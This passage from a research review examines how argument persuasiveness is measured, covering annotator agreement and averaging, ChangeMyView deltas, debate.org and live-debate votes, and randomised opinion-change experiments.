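Robinson and colleagues conclude that the AI systems were better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically. That may be right, but the formal ranking is a weak measure of logic. Each AI system decided for itself whether it had conceded, so a system that rarely conceded could avoid defeat, and one that conceded readily could lose despite good arguments. The formal ranking also draws on 192 results, compared with 9,702 crowdworker judgements, and the researchers calculated no margins of error,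 so some of the mismatch between the rankings could be chance. Neither ranking measures whether anyone changed their mind, since the debaters argued for assigned positions and the crowdworkers answered only about the excerpts and their own confidence.

### Why averaging helps

Annotators who rarely agree can still produce a stable ranking, because the ranking pools many judgements. Each debater was compared with 21 others, with 42 judgements per pairing, so each debater's score draws on 882 judgements.

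To see how pooling works, suppose a rating is the sum of a shared part, which reflects how annotators in general respond to the text, and an individual part, which differs between annotators. The shared part accounts for 15% of the variation in ratings and the individual part for 85%, so the reliability of a single rating is 0.15.

If ten people rate each text, averaging leaves the shared part alone, but the individual parts partly cancel and their variance shrinks to a tenth, from 85 to 8.5. The reliability of the average is 15 / (15 + 8.5), or about 0.64. With thirty people it is 15 / (15 + 2.8), or about 0.84. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same results for any number of raters k and any single-rating reliability r:

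Reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A reliability of 0.84 means that if another thirty people from the same population rated the texts, their averages would correlate at about 0.84 with those of the first thirty. This assumes that people judge independently. If they can see each other's ratings, they may err in the same direction, and averaging won't remove those shared errors.

An average rating can therefore be reliable even when annotators agree little with each other. Hayes and Krippendorff make the same distinction when they reject Cronbach's alpha (not to be confused with Krippendorff's alpha) as a measure of agreement. They argue that it suits measuring the reliability of an average but doesn't show how much individual judges agree.

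### A reliable average can measure the wrong thing

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, call reliability a prerequisite for demonstrating validity. Reliability isn't enough by itself, because annotators can share tastes that have little to do with what changes people's minds.

Suppose that 3 points of the shared 15% in the example above reflect how much a text changes readers' minds, and the other 12 reflect a common liking for polished writing. Suppose also that polished texts change no more minds than clumsy ones. The average's correlation with changed minds is then √(3/V), where V is the total variance of the average.

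| Annotators per text | Reliability of the average | Correlation with changed minds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Adding annotators improves both figures at first, but the correlation with changed minds can't rise above 0.45, because all the annotators share the liking for polish and averaging doesn't remove it. The 3 and the 12 are invented, and no agreement statistic could supply the real values, because it would be the same if the two were swapped.

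In *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff treats agreement between coders as weaker evidence than a match with a trusted standard, though he says such standards are rarely available. For persuasion, recorded changes of opinion could serve as that standard, but researchers would have to collect them.

### What disagreement can show about audiences

The Spearman-Brown formula treats whatever is particular to one annotator's rating as noise. Some of it may reflect a real difference between audiences, which a campaigner would want to know about.

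El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *Challenge or Empower*, looked for such differences in 1,000 New York Times editorials from 2005 to 2007. They recruited 12 liberals and 12 conservatives, classified by a Pew Research Center political quiz. Three people from each side read each editorial, without its title or source, and reported whether it had challenged their stance, reinforced it or done neither. Alpha was 0.32 among liberals and 0.29 among conservatives, but 0.16 for the two groups combined.

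Liberals said an editorial had reinforced their stance in 65% of readings, compared with 46% for conservatives. Conservatives more often reported no effect. They said an editorial had challenged their stance only slightly more often than liberals did (347 readings compared with 340), which is surprising because the newspaper leans left. Perhaps readers find it easier to dismiss an unwelcome editorial than to be troubled by it.

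Averaging can make editorials with very different effects look alike. One editorial in the collection, about New York police officers who killed an unarmed man, Sean Bell, reinforced the liberals' stance and challenged the conservatives'. Another, about pleasant June weather, affected neither group. If researchers scored "reinforced" as 1, "no effect" as 0 and "challenged" as −1, both editorials would average about zero.

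Readers said they had changed sides in only 68 of the 6,000 readings. Even these are weak evidence that the text persuaded anyone, because El Baff and colleagues didn't record opinions beforehand and asked about changing sides only when a reader felt strongly challenged. Politics explains only part of the disagreement, since readers on the same political side still disagreed a good deal.

The quiz sorted readers into groups before they judged anything, which matters because grouping people by how much their judgements agree tends to raise agreement within groups even when the differences are partly accidental. In *ARGUS* (2026), annotators decided whether comments in arguments contained a story, and their agreement was 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance. The researchers then sorted the annotators by how often they agreed with each other. This produced two groups with agreement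 of 0.50 and 0.61, and the researchers concluded that the groups had stable differences in perspective. A better test of stability would be whether the same groups reappear when the annotators label new comments.

Readers can differ in feelings as well as politics. For the ContArgA corpus, Greschner, Weber and Klinger (2025), in *Trust Me, I Can Convince You*, took 800 short arguments from the collections of Habernal and Gurevych and of IBM. Five people responded to each argument, imagining a town-hall meeting where, for example, an old woman made it at the microphone. They reported their emotions and rated how convincing the argument was "for you" from 1 to 5. Agreement on convincingness was low, with an alpha of 0.06. One argument for mandatory retirement got a 4 from someone who mainly felt guilt, a 3 from someone who felt relief, a 2 from someone who felt sadness, and 1s from two people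 who felt disgust and surprise.

Across all 4,000 responses, convincingness correlated with trust at 0.58 and with relief at 0.51. Its correlations with anger and disgust were weaker and negative, at about −0.2. These are individual-level correlations between answers the same person gave in one sitting, so they don't show that making readers feel trust would make an argument more convincing. For example, someone who already favours mandatory retirement may feel relief when it is defended and also call the defence convincing.

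Greschner and colleagues asked people for their stance on the topic before and after each argument. They describe an observed change of stance as a psychologically more valid measure than convincingness ratings, but their published analysis uses the ratings.

Ratings of convincingness also vary with how readers imagine the speaker. Weber, Greschner and Klinger (2026) studied this in *Says Who?*, a follow-up on the same corpus. Participants who found an argument more convincing tended to picture someone more agreeable (a correlation of 0.39), more conscientious (0.22) and better educated (0.20). Participants who agreed with the argument's side also tended to picture someone more like themselves, but these correlations were small. Different participants' descriptions of the same speaker had almost no words in common. For example, one participant called a speaker "well-educated" and another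 called the same speaker "naive".

The direction of influence is unclear. A good argument may make its author seem pleasant, which Weber and colleagues compare to the halo effect, in which one attractive quality improves people's view of the rest. Or readers may picture a pleasant author first and be persuaded more easily. In either case, removing details about the writer doesn't stop annotators from thinking about the writer. If researchers cut the mention of nine years of bus driving from the flats reply, each annotator may imagine a different writer.

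### Keeping individual judgements or publishing one score

Romberg and colleagues argue for a perspectivist approach, in which researchers publish each annotator's judgements and study how they differ. They point out that a majority vote can erase a small group's view. A model trained on averaged labels also learns the annotators' standards, and most datasets contain little information about who the annotators were.

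They tested how much this could matter using 304 online debate arguments that experts, students and crowdworkers had all rated on a three-point scale. They imagined a model that had learned one group's average ratings perfectly, then compared its predictions with another group's averages. For effectiveness, a perfect model of the experts would miss the students' averages by a mean of 0.71 points, more than a third of the scale's two-point range.

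A single score can help people make decisions, such as which leaflet a charity should print when it can print only one, even if readers differ. An average treatment effect is also an average over people, so comparing it with an average label is reasonable. If Coppock is right that different groups usually shift in the same direction by similar amounts, separate labels for each group may add little to a prediction of who will change their mind.

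Individual judgements can also be mostly noise. Greschner and colleagues say their low alpha doesn't suggest poor data, and Robinson and colleagues similarly attribute theirs to subjectivity. Both teams may be right, and Greschner's team used seven attention checks, but careless annotators would produce low alphas too. One way to distinguish subjectivity from carelessness is to ask the same people to rate the same texts again some weeks later. Stable tastes should produce similar answers, though people who remember their first answers may repeat them.

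Average ratings are less reliable when they come from small groups. If a single ContArgA rating has a reliability of 0.06, the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of only 0.24 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Reaching 0.8 would take about 63 people per argument. A researcher who wanted separate scores that reliable for liberals and conservatives would need about 63 of each, unless people within each group agreed more closely.

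The case for publishing the individual judgements along with the average is stronger than the case for publishing the average alone, because readers can't recover the judgements from an average. As Romberg and colleagues acknowledge, publishing them reduces annotators' privacy. The problem is worse when a dataset also records annotators' ages, politics or religion. A published average would also be more useful with a statement of whose judgements it averages.

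### What expert training adds

Experts agreed with each other most on the 304 debate arguments, with an alpha for overall quality of 0.44, compared with 0.23 among students and 0.14 among crowdworkers. Training and shared definitions probably explain much of the difference, and these experts had an unusual advantage because they had written the definitions. Even so, their alpha for effectiveness was only 0.31.

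In a second collection, of 538 arguments, experts again agreed with one another more than crowdworkers did about effectiveness (0.27 against 0.15). The gap was much smaller for logical cogency (0.18 against 0.16).

Agreement within a group was also a poor guide to whether it judged as the experts did. The students agreed with one another more than the crowdworkers did, but their average ratings of overall quality differed from the experts' by 0.69 points, compared with 0.43 for the crowdworkers. The students may have shared a different understanding of quality from the experts.

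Training can help annotators apply a definition consistently and notice faults a casual reader would miss. A specialist might see that the flats reply offers no evidence that new building lowers rents. But training can't give the specialist the poster's opinions, worries about traffic or willingness to trust a former bus driver. Romberg and colleagues found that annotators recruited in-house were highly educated wherever datasets recorded their education, and that many worked in language technology or related fields. When a few such people agree that an argument is effective, they may be describing its effect on people like themselves.

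## How debate forums record changed minds

The poster in the flats example reported that the reply had changed their own view, which no annotator could do. Online forums and public debates have recorded thousands of outcomes like this one. But these records are by-products of people arguing, and they have gaps that a planned experiment would not.

### From a post to a delta

ChangeMyView opened in January 2013 and had more than 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). Someone starts a discussion by posting an opinion they hold but accept may be wrong, and explaining their reasoning in at least 500 characters. The rules require the poster to engage with the people who respond, and forbid those people from simply agreeing.

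When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta symbol and explains how and why the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. The forum asks anyone whose view has changed to award a delta, whether or not they wrote the original post, according to instructions quoted in The Next Web (2019).

A delta can mark a partial change of mind. Malone (2017) reported on Liz Weeks, a poster who judged gifts by how much good they did the recipient. Other users found this cold, and 35 pages of argument did not sway her. Then someone accepted her idea of what gifts are for, but pointed out that cash doesn't always do the recipient the most good, because people don't always know the best thing to buy themselves. Weeks called this "a very good point" and awarded a delta. She seems to have given up a conclusion about cash and kept her general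 view of gifts. Deltas don't show how much a view has changed, so the record would look the same if she had abandoned both.

Researchers download discussions and mark a reply as successful if the original poster answered it with a comment containing a delta, and as unsuccessful otherwise. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) did this in *Winning Arguments* for discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. They counted only deltas from the original poster and left out discussions whose poster had since deleted their account. The resulting dataset contains 20,626 discussions with about 1.26 million posts and replies. Researchers still use it. *ARGUS*, for example, used it to analyse storytelling and persuasion.

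The success rate depends heavily on whether researchers count discussions or comments. Among discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, about 30% of posters awarded a delta. *In Opinion Holders' Shoes* (Guo, Zhang and Singh, 2020) found in the same data that only about 2% of individual comments win one. So most comments fail even in discussions where the poster changes their mind.

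### Comparing replies to the same post

Some opinions are easier to change than others. If researchers compared all the winning replies with all the losing ones, they could mistake an easy poster for a good argument. Tan and colleagues therefore matched replies within a discussion. For each challenger who won a delta, they looked for an unsuccessful challenger to the same post whose first reply used the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity, after removing common words such as "the", as

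Similarity = (number of different words found in both replies) / (number found in either)

Suppose the winning reply about rents contains 40 different words, another reply contains 50, and 15 words appear in both. Together they contain 75 different words, so their similarity is 15/75, or 0.2. If a reply about parking also contains 50 different words but shares only 5 with the winner, its similarity is 5/85, or about 0.06. The researchers would pair the winner with the reply that scored 0.2. Two replies with similar vocabulary probably make similar claims, so a comparison between them depends more on how each writer made the case.

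They used only discussions with at least ten challengers, and only first replies of at least 50 words, which excluded most simple questions. This gave 3,456 pairs for building a statistical model and 807 later pairs for testing it. The model had to pick which reply in each pair won the delta, so guessing would be right half the time.

Length alone predicted the winning reply in a pair about 60% of the time, with longer replies tending to win. Measures of word overlap between the reply and the original post did better, at 65.1%. They did nearly as well when the researchers removed length as a clue by cutting the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Content words from the post made up a smaller share of winning replies than of losing ones. Tan and colleagues suggest that different content words can signal a new perspective. For example, a reply might introduce rents to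 someone who had written only about traffic.

Winning replies also had more links and calmer wording, both at full length and after the researchers shortened them. They contained more hedges too, such as "it could be the case", but only at full length, so that pattern may partly reflect length. Even the best of these models picked the wrong reply in about a third of pairs.

In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were also about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Replying early helped first-time users of the forum too, so experienced debaters arriving first can't fully explain the advantage. Perhaps posters read early replies more carefully, or others have already made the best points by the time the tenth challenger replies.

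Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster succeeded more often than those who had none, but those who had a lot almost never succeeded. Challengers who had written five replies in an exchange won a delta about once in 3,000 cases, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more won one. Tan and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may reflect "futile insistence". Another possible reason is that a poster who has changed their mind has little left to argue about, so long exchanges would mostly involve unconvinced posters even if persistence did no harm.

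### Readers' ratings of the same comments

*The Consent Of The Crowd Detected In An Open Forum* (Mano, Dalle and Tomasik, 2020) describes ChangeMyView's dual reward system, in which comments can win deltas and anyone can also vote them up or down. An upvote is a loose persuasiveness label, since people may upvote a comment they find funny or already agree with. Upvotes are also a poor independent check on deltas, because votes affect the order in which replies appear, and the poster may be more likely to read a popular reply.

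Guo and colleagues separately asked 29 US military reservists to read 72 discussions and rate each comment's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Agreement among the raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40. Comments that had won a delta averaged 3.42, and the others averaged 3.18. The correlation between a comment's average rating and whether it had won a delta was only 0.16.

That correlation looks worse than it is, because only 102 of the 2,946 comments had won a delta. If the ratings followed a bell curve and those 102 comments had the 102 highest ratings, the correlation would still be only about 0.42. Guo and colleagues also report a statistic that is less sensitive to this rarity. A randomly chosen comment with a delta had a higher average rating than a randomly chosen comment without one about 77% of the time. Even this figure may make the ratings look better than they are,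 since the reservists also rated the posters' own comments, which can't win the poster's delta.

The ratings therefore gave some information about which comments had won a delta, but not enough to identify them. The reservists gave a 4 or a 5 to many more comments than had won deltas, and they tended to favour long comments. Some of the comments they rated highly may have changed a mind without earning a delta, but the forum's records can't show how many.

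### Two kinds of vote on debate.org

On debate.org, the same voters labelled the debaters' performance and recorded whether their own minds had changed. Two users argued opposite sides of a claim such as "Preschool is a waste of time", usually over three or more rounds, and other users then voted. Each voter stated which side they had agreed with before the debate and which they agreed with afterwards. These answers earned neither debater any points. Voters also judged the debaters on four counts, and could declare a tie on any of them. *Towards Understanding Persuasion in Computational Argumentation* (Durmus, 2021) lists three points for more convincing arguments, two for more reliable sources, and one each for conduct and for spelling and grammar.

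A voter might oppose the flats both before and after a debate about them, but think the supporter argued better and used better sources. The supporter then gets five points from that voter without changing the voter's mind. The site declared winners on points, but researchers can instead count the debater who brought more voters over to their side as the winner.

Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 of these debates and 198,759 votes, and compared the two kinds of vote. Of the four judgements, "more convincing arguments" correlated most strongly with winning over more voters. This is some evidence that the label is valid, but each voter gave both answers on one form after the debate, and someone who has just said that a debater changed their mind will probably also say that the debater argued convincingly. Voters also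 had to report their position before the debate from memory.

Durmus and Cardie then asked whether a voter's beliefs or the debaters' language better predicted which debater the voter would favour. One test used debates between people of different religious outlooks, such as an atheist and a Christian. They kept only voters who shared one of those outlooks and had changed their stance, and predicted which debater had convinced each voter. The other test used debates between a liberal and a conservative. They predicted which debater would get more points from each liberal or conservative voter, including voters who hadn't changed their stance.

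The table gives the percentage of correct predictions from the best set of clues of each kind. "Beliefs" means how closely the voter's beliefs matched each debater's. The baseline always picks whichever side won more often.

| Prediction | Debates | Baseline | Beliefs | Language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who changed the voter's stance | Religion | 56.1 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Who changed the voter's stance | All topics | 57.3 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 65.7 |
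| Who got more points | Politics | 50.9 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 81.8 |
| Who got more points | All topics | 51.8 | 74.0 | 56.9 | 75.2 |

Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language. The results for points strongly support this, but for changes of stance, beliefs have only a small lead across all topics and none in debates about religion. Points may therefore depend more than changes of stance on whose side the voter was already on, which would be a serious weakness in a persuasiveness label. However, the type of vote may not be the whole explanation, because one of the two tests concerns religion and the other politics, and only one is limited to people who changed their stance.

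The comparison also put language at a disadvantage, because a model that uses only the text must make the same prediction for everyone who votes on a debate, even when the voters disagree. In the politics debates, no such model could have scored above 75.4%, which is below the score of the model that used beliefs. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, so they may have favoured a debater for being a fellow liberal, regardless of what the debater wrote.

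A change of stance could also mean either that an undecided person picked a side or that someone switched sides, and combining the two would treat them as equivalent. In a slightly larger version of the dataset, Durmus studied 4,360 votes from people who had been undecided and 2,642 from people who had switched. The clues that best predicted the winner differed somewhat between the groups.

### Audience votes at live debates

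At an Oxford-style debate, two teams argue for and against a motion, and the audience votes for, against or undecided both before and after. The team whose share of the vote rises more wins, so a team can win even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 20 | 38 | +18 |
| Against | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Undecided | 20 | 0 | −20 |

The supporters win, although 62 of the 100 people voted against the flats at the end. The totals don't show who changed their votes. Perhaps 18 undecided people joined the supporters, 2 joined the opponents, and nobody switched sides. But the totals would be the same if 10 opponents had become supporters, while 8 undecided people joined the supporters and 12 joined the opponents.

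The scoring also favours the less popular side, which has more people left to win over. The supporters could have gained up to 80 votes, but the opponents only 40. An audience member who knows the rule could vote "undecided" beforehand to make their team's gain look bigger.

For *Debate Outcome Prediction using Automatic Persuasiveness Evaluation and Counterargument Relations*, Shirafuji, Rzepka and Araki collected 321 written debates from idebate.org, where visitors gave their opinion on a five-point scale before and after reading. One motion defended a Tennessee law protecting teachers who explore the merits of creationism. Support rose from 31% to 38%, and opposition fell from 66% to 63%. The researchers counted strong opinions double and declared the supporters the winners. But the share of readers strongly against the motion rose from 57% to 63%, so some readers seem to have become more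 opposed to it even though its supporters won.

Most research on live debates uses Intelligence Squared, an American series with expert speakers. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studied 108 of its debates. In one, on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour gained 20 percentage points and the other side gained 5. In 30% of the debates, the two gains differed by less than 10 points. Winning teams more often took up points their opponents had raised during the discussion, usually to challenge them. Using patterns like this, Zhang and colleagues predicted the winner in 63% to 65% of debates, compared with 60% using the audience's laughter and applause.

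Two studies compared labels with these shifts in votes and got different results. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, had three annotators read arguments, grouped by topic, from 20 Intelligence Squared debates without telling them who had won. The annotators judged 44.4% of topics strong for the side that won and 30.1% strong for the side that lost. All three found more strong topics on the winning sides, although their agreement on individual topics was low (an alpha of 0.32). The sample is small, but the result suggests that outsiders can sometimes recognise the arguments of the side that gained more votes.

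Shirafuji and colleagues had less success with idebate.org. They trained a model on the persuasiveness scores that Persing and Ng had collected for other debates on the same site, then used it to score every argument in their own 321 debates. Choosing the side with the higher average score identified the winner 51.1% of the time. Always choosing the side against the motion would have been right 53.9% of the time.

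This is only weak evidence against the labels themselves, because the model's errors could have hidden a real relationship. When the researchers tested the model on Persing and Ng's data, it gave 64% of arguments the wrong score, and its scores were off by an average of more than one point on the six-point scale. Adding information about which arguments answered each other raised accuracy to 60.1%, but the researchers chose the settings that worked best on those same debates, so the method might do worse on new ones.

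### What the records prove, and how far matching helps

A delta with an explanation is good evidence that someone thought a particular reply had changed their view. Researchers usually want to draw a more general conclusion, such as that one kind of reply is more persuasive than another. Matching helps with some of the obstacles to that conclusion but makes at least one worse.

One obstacle is that posters are volunteers who have chosen the topic, admitted that they may be wrong and invited strangers to argue. Because matched replies answer the same poster, the poster's open-mindedness can't explain why one reply in a pair beat the other. But every pair comes from someone who awarded a delta, so the pairs contain no information about people who never do, or who would never post. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion may work differently where people are less open-minded. It is also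 hard to tell which posters are open to change. When Tan and colleagues showed people two original posts in a pilot study and asked which poster's view could be changed, the answers were no better than guesses.

A missing delta is also hard to interpret. The poster may have rejected the reply, never read it, shifted slightly, or changed their mind a week later. Guo and colleagues point out that the forum can't force anyone to give a delta. *Change My View?* (2026) describes the delta as an idiosyncratic signal that almost certainly understates smaller shifts of opinion. Tan and colleagues reduced the problem by requiring the poster to have commented after at least three unsuccessful challenges, but the poster still may not have read the particular reply in the pair.

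Several replies may also contribute to one change of mind. Guo and colleagues give the example of a poster they call Alice, who thinks that random encounters are a bad feature in video games. Bob replies that the feature survived because people liked it, and Alice ignores the point. Chris and Dave argue with her about whether being addictive makes a game good. Then Ella mentions that people who like gambling enjoy this sort of thing, and Alice changes her view. Bob and Ella made much the same point, but the dataset labels Ella a success and the other three failures.

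Matching makes this problem worse because it pairs each winner with the losing reply that has the most similar vocabulary, which is often the one most likely to have made the same point. If Bob's reply prepared Alice for Ella's, comparing the two would count Bob's as a failure even though it helped change her mind. An early reply can also win the delta before a later one repeats its point to someone who is already convinced. Posters who gave any deltas gave an average of 1.5, so they sometimes credited more than one reply, but they could credit only the replies whose influence they noticed.

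Forum customs can affect awards without affecting opinions. ChangeMyView celebrates changing one's mind, so a poster might give a delta to seem open-minded or to thank someone for a patient answer. Having to explain the award probably discourages some of this. A challenger's past deltas also appear beside their name, as *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) notes, and a long record may impress posters. Matching holds the poster's generosity constant, but the two challengers can still differ in reputation and manners. *ARGUS* does more to account for reputation. Its statistical model of 963,253 comments gave each commenter and each poster their own underlying rate of deltas and adjusted for length. But the model can't show whether calm wording changes more minds or makes posters more willing to admit that their minds have changed.

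Finally, nobody randomly assigned the replies. Challengers chose which posts to answer and what to write, and someone who adds links may also know more about the subject. Matching replies on vocabulary removes some differences in content but can't equalise the writers' knowledge, the quality of their reasoning or when they replied. Tan and colleagues say they don't claim that any of their patterns is causal, and Durmus says the same of the debate.org results. If the rents reply had won a delta and contained three links, nobody could tell from the record whether it would have won without them. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read the reply with or without the links.

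## Measuring opinion change in randomised experiments

In the invented experiment on the flats reply, support ended up one point higher among people who read the reply than among people who read an unrelated text. This difference is an estimate of the reply's average treatment effect.

### The average treatment effect

Each participant has two possible answers: the one they would give after reading the reply, Yᵢ(1), and the one they would give without reading it, Yᵢ(0). The difference is the reply's effect on that person. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences across all N people:

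ATE = (1/N) · Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Nobody can calculate this directly, because each person can give only one of the two answers. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, set out the usual way round the problem, which is to compare group averages:

Estimated ATE = (mean answer of those who read the reply) − (mean answer of those who did not)

Random assignment makes the estimate fair because it leaves to chance who reads the reply. On average, this gives the two groups the same mix of ages, politics and existing opinions, so the second group's answers show what the readers would have said without the reply.

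The second group is the control group, and the meaning of the effect depends on what its members read. Comparing the reply with an unrelated text estimates how much reading the reply changes opinion, whereas comparing it with another argument for the flats estimates only which of the two changes opinion more.

Many researchers also ask for people's opinions beforehand. This makes the estimate more precise, because people differ from each other far more than one text is likely to move them, though a fair comparison doesn't require it. Suppose one reader goes from 20 to 22 and another from 80 to 82. Their final answers are 60 points apart, but both moved by 2 points. Researchers can also use the earlier answers to check whether undecided people moved more than committed ones. They still need the control group, because a reader who goes from 40 to 45 might have done so without reading the text.

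### What asking twice does to the answers

People who have just given an opinion may want to seem consistent when asked again, or may guess that the researchers hope to see a change. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested whether asking for opinions before the treatment distorts results. Across six experiments, they found no significant difference between the effects measured with and without the earlier question, and the estimates were much more precise with it.

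A larger test found some distortion from asking people's opinions before the treatment. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six experiments on 13,163 American adults recruited through three survey companies. In three of the experiments, a random subset of participants gave their opinion both before and after the treatment, and the rest gave it only afterwards. One of these experiments told people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget. In one company's sample, this information raised support for foreign aid by 11.1 points out of 100 among people asked only afterwards, but by 6.8 points among people asked twice.

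Three experiments, each run on three samples, gave nine such comparisons. In all nine, the effect was smaller when people had answered beforehand, by about a quarter on average, although only three of the differences were statistically significant on their own. This pattern suggests that people stick to their first answers. If they were mainly trying to please the researchers, asking twice should have made the effects larger. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking beforehand in most experiments, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias.

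Some researchers go further and show everyone both messages, asking for an opinion after each. The risk is that the first message still affects people when they answer about the second. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that if half the participants see the messages in each order, the combined estimate is

Estimate = true difference + (carryover gap) / 2

The carryover gap is the leftover effect of message B on people who read B first, minus the leftover effect of message A on people who read A first. Suppose A raises support for the flats by four points and B by two, so the true difference is two points. If people who read B first keep one point of its effect and people who read A first keep three, the gap is −2 points and the estimated difference is one point, half the true difference.

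Researchers often test for carryover and combine the data if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test is generally less likely to detect a carryover gap than the experiment is to detect a treatment effect of the same size, so failing to find a gap is only weak evidence that none exists. But when they reanalysed published studies, many of the conclusions still held under plausible amounts of carryover.

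### An experiment on readers of forum arguments

Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, measured belief change among people reading other people's online arguments. They took exchanges from 4forums.com about topics such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty, and used annotators' scores to select very factual and very emotional ones. In a factual example, someone corrects another user's estimate of what an execution costs. In an emotional one, someone argues that a person who breaks into a home and threatens a family deserves serious injury. For comparison, they used professionally written summaries of both sides from ProCon.org.

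The researchers had already given 637 crowdworkers a short personality test. Participants answered a question such as "Should the death penalty be allowed?" on a slider, read one of the three kinds of text, and answered again with the text still in front of them. This produced 5,185 pairs of answers. The table gives the average change, with people who started near either end of the scale in a separate column.

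| Text | Started near an end of the scale | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Factual forum exchange | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Emotional forum exchange | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Balanced summaries moved answers more than the forum exchanges did. Overall, people who started near an end of the scale moved less (0.43 against 0.51). Lukin and colleagues describe the slider as running from −5 to 5, but they define a firm opinion using a scale from 1 to 5. A half-point change would be 5% of the longer scale or 12.5% of the shorter one.

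It is hard to tell how much of this change was persuasion. A balanced summary gives arguments for both sides, so it has no obvious direction in which to move a reader, and the averages seem to measure how far people moved regardless of direction. If so, random variation in their answers would count as change. If nobody were persuaded, but each answer varied randomly around the person's real position with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average distance between the two answers would still be about 0.34. A control group that read an unrelated text would have shown how much answers change without persuasion. The comparison between firm and moderate opinions also has a weakness, because someone already at the end of the slider can move in only one direction.

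To study personality, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict whether each person's opinion would shift strongly one way, strongly the other way, or not much. They scored it on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. For emotional arguments, adding all five personality traits raised the score from 0.44 to 0.56. The gains were much smaller for factual arguments (0.46 to 0.49) and balanced summaries (0.51 to 0.52).

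Lukin and colleagues conclude that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments. Each trait did improve the predictions for emotional arguments, but it could do so whether people with more of it changed their opinions more or less, so these scores don't show the direction of the effect. A stronger test would randomly assign people to emotional or factual versions of the same argument and compare the effects at different levels of each trait.

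### Why asking people whether they changed their minds fails

Asking readers "Did this reply make you more or less supportive of the flats?" would be much cheaper, but a long-standing supporter may answer "more" simply to say that they support the flats. Graham and Coppock call it response substitution when people answer with their present attitude instead of the change in it.

Their opening example is a poll from Alabama's 2017 Senate election. Pollsters asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Most of them probably meant that they still supported him, although some commentators took the answer literally.

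Graham and Coppock tested such questions against a randomised experiment, using the case of a little-known Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment by a Democratic colleague. He denied the accusation. One group of participants read about him and the accusation, and said whether it made them more or less likely to support him. In a separate experiment, some people read the accusation and others didn't, and everyone rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to vote for him.

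| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said the accusation made them less likely to support him | 87% | 24% |
| Effect in the randomised experiment | 0.02 points | −2.01 points |

The self-reports suggest that he lost support mainly among Democrats, but in the experiment he lost it among Republicans. Democrats presumably supported him little to begin with and used the question to express disapproval.

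If people use the change question to express an attitude, letting them state that attitude first should make their answers about change more accurate. Graham and Coppock therefore asked some participants how likely they were to support the legislator before asking about change. The share of Democrats who said "less likely" fell from 87% to 63%, while the share among Republicans rose from 24% to 38%. Across nine topics, asking for the attitude first reduced reports of any change by about 10 percentage points, so response substitution explains part of the problem.

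They propose instead asking people to state their present opinion, then to imagine that they had never received the information and say how they would have answered. For the flats, a reader might give 60 now and guess 58 without the reply, which means they believe the reply raised their answer by two points. Participants who haven't seen the information give their opinion, then read the information and answer again.

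Graham and Coppock tested both kinds of question on ten pieces of information, treating Democrats and Republicans separately, and compared the answers with the results of randomised experiments. The ordinary change question gave the wrong direction in 12 of the 20 cases, and the question about an imagined alternative did so in 3. Some of the experimental effects were close to zero, so their direction was partly luck, but the ordinary question still did no better than guessing, which would be wrong in about ten of 20 cases.

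People's guesses about themselves are still unreliable. In 6 of the 20 cases, the imagined alternative differed significantly from the experimental result. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* also makes the new question look slightly worse than the original article did. The article says that in all three cases where the question's estimate had the wrong sign, neither that estimate nor the experiment's was distinguishable from zero. This is true of only two. In the third, Democrats believed that the accusation had lowered their support for the legislator by 0.49 points, clearly more than zero, while the experiment found no loss. The other corrections fix two slightly wrong figures and a table with two headings swapped, and do not change the main conclusion.

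These results also matter for the labels and forum records in earlier sections. Some items on Thomas and colleagues' scale of perceived persuasiveness ask raters to judge a message's effect on themselves. Debate.org voters had to recall their earlier position, and people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Response substitution is probably less of a problem for deltas, because posters state their view first and awarding a delta goes against that view.

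### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether the argument about rents raises support for the flats more than an argument about local shops. They randomly assign people to read one or the other. The number needed for each message is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / d²

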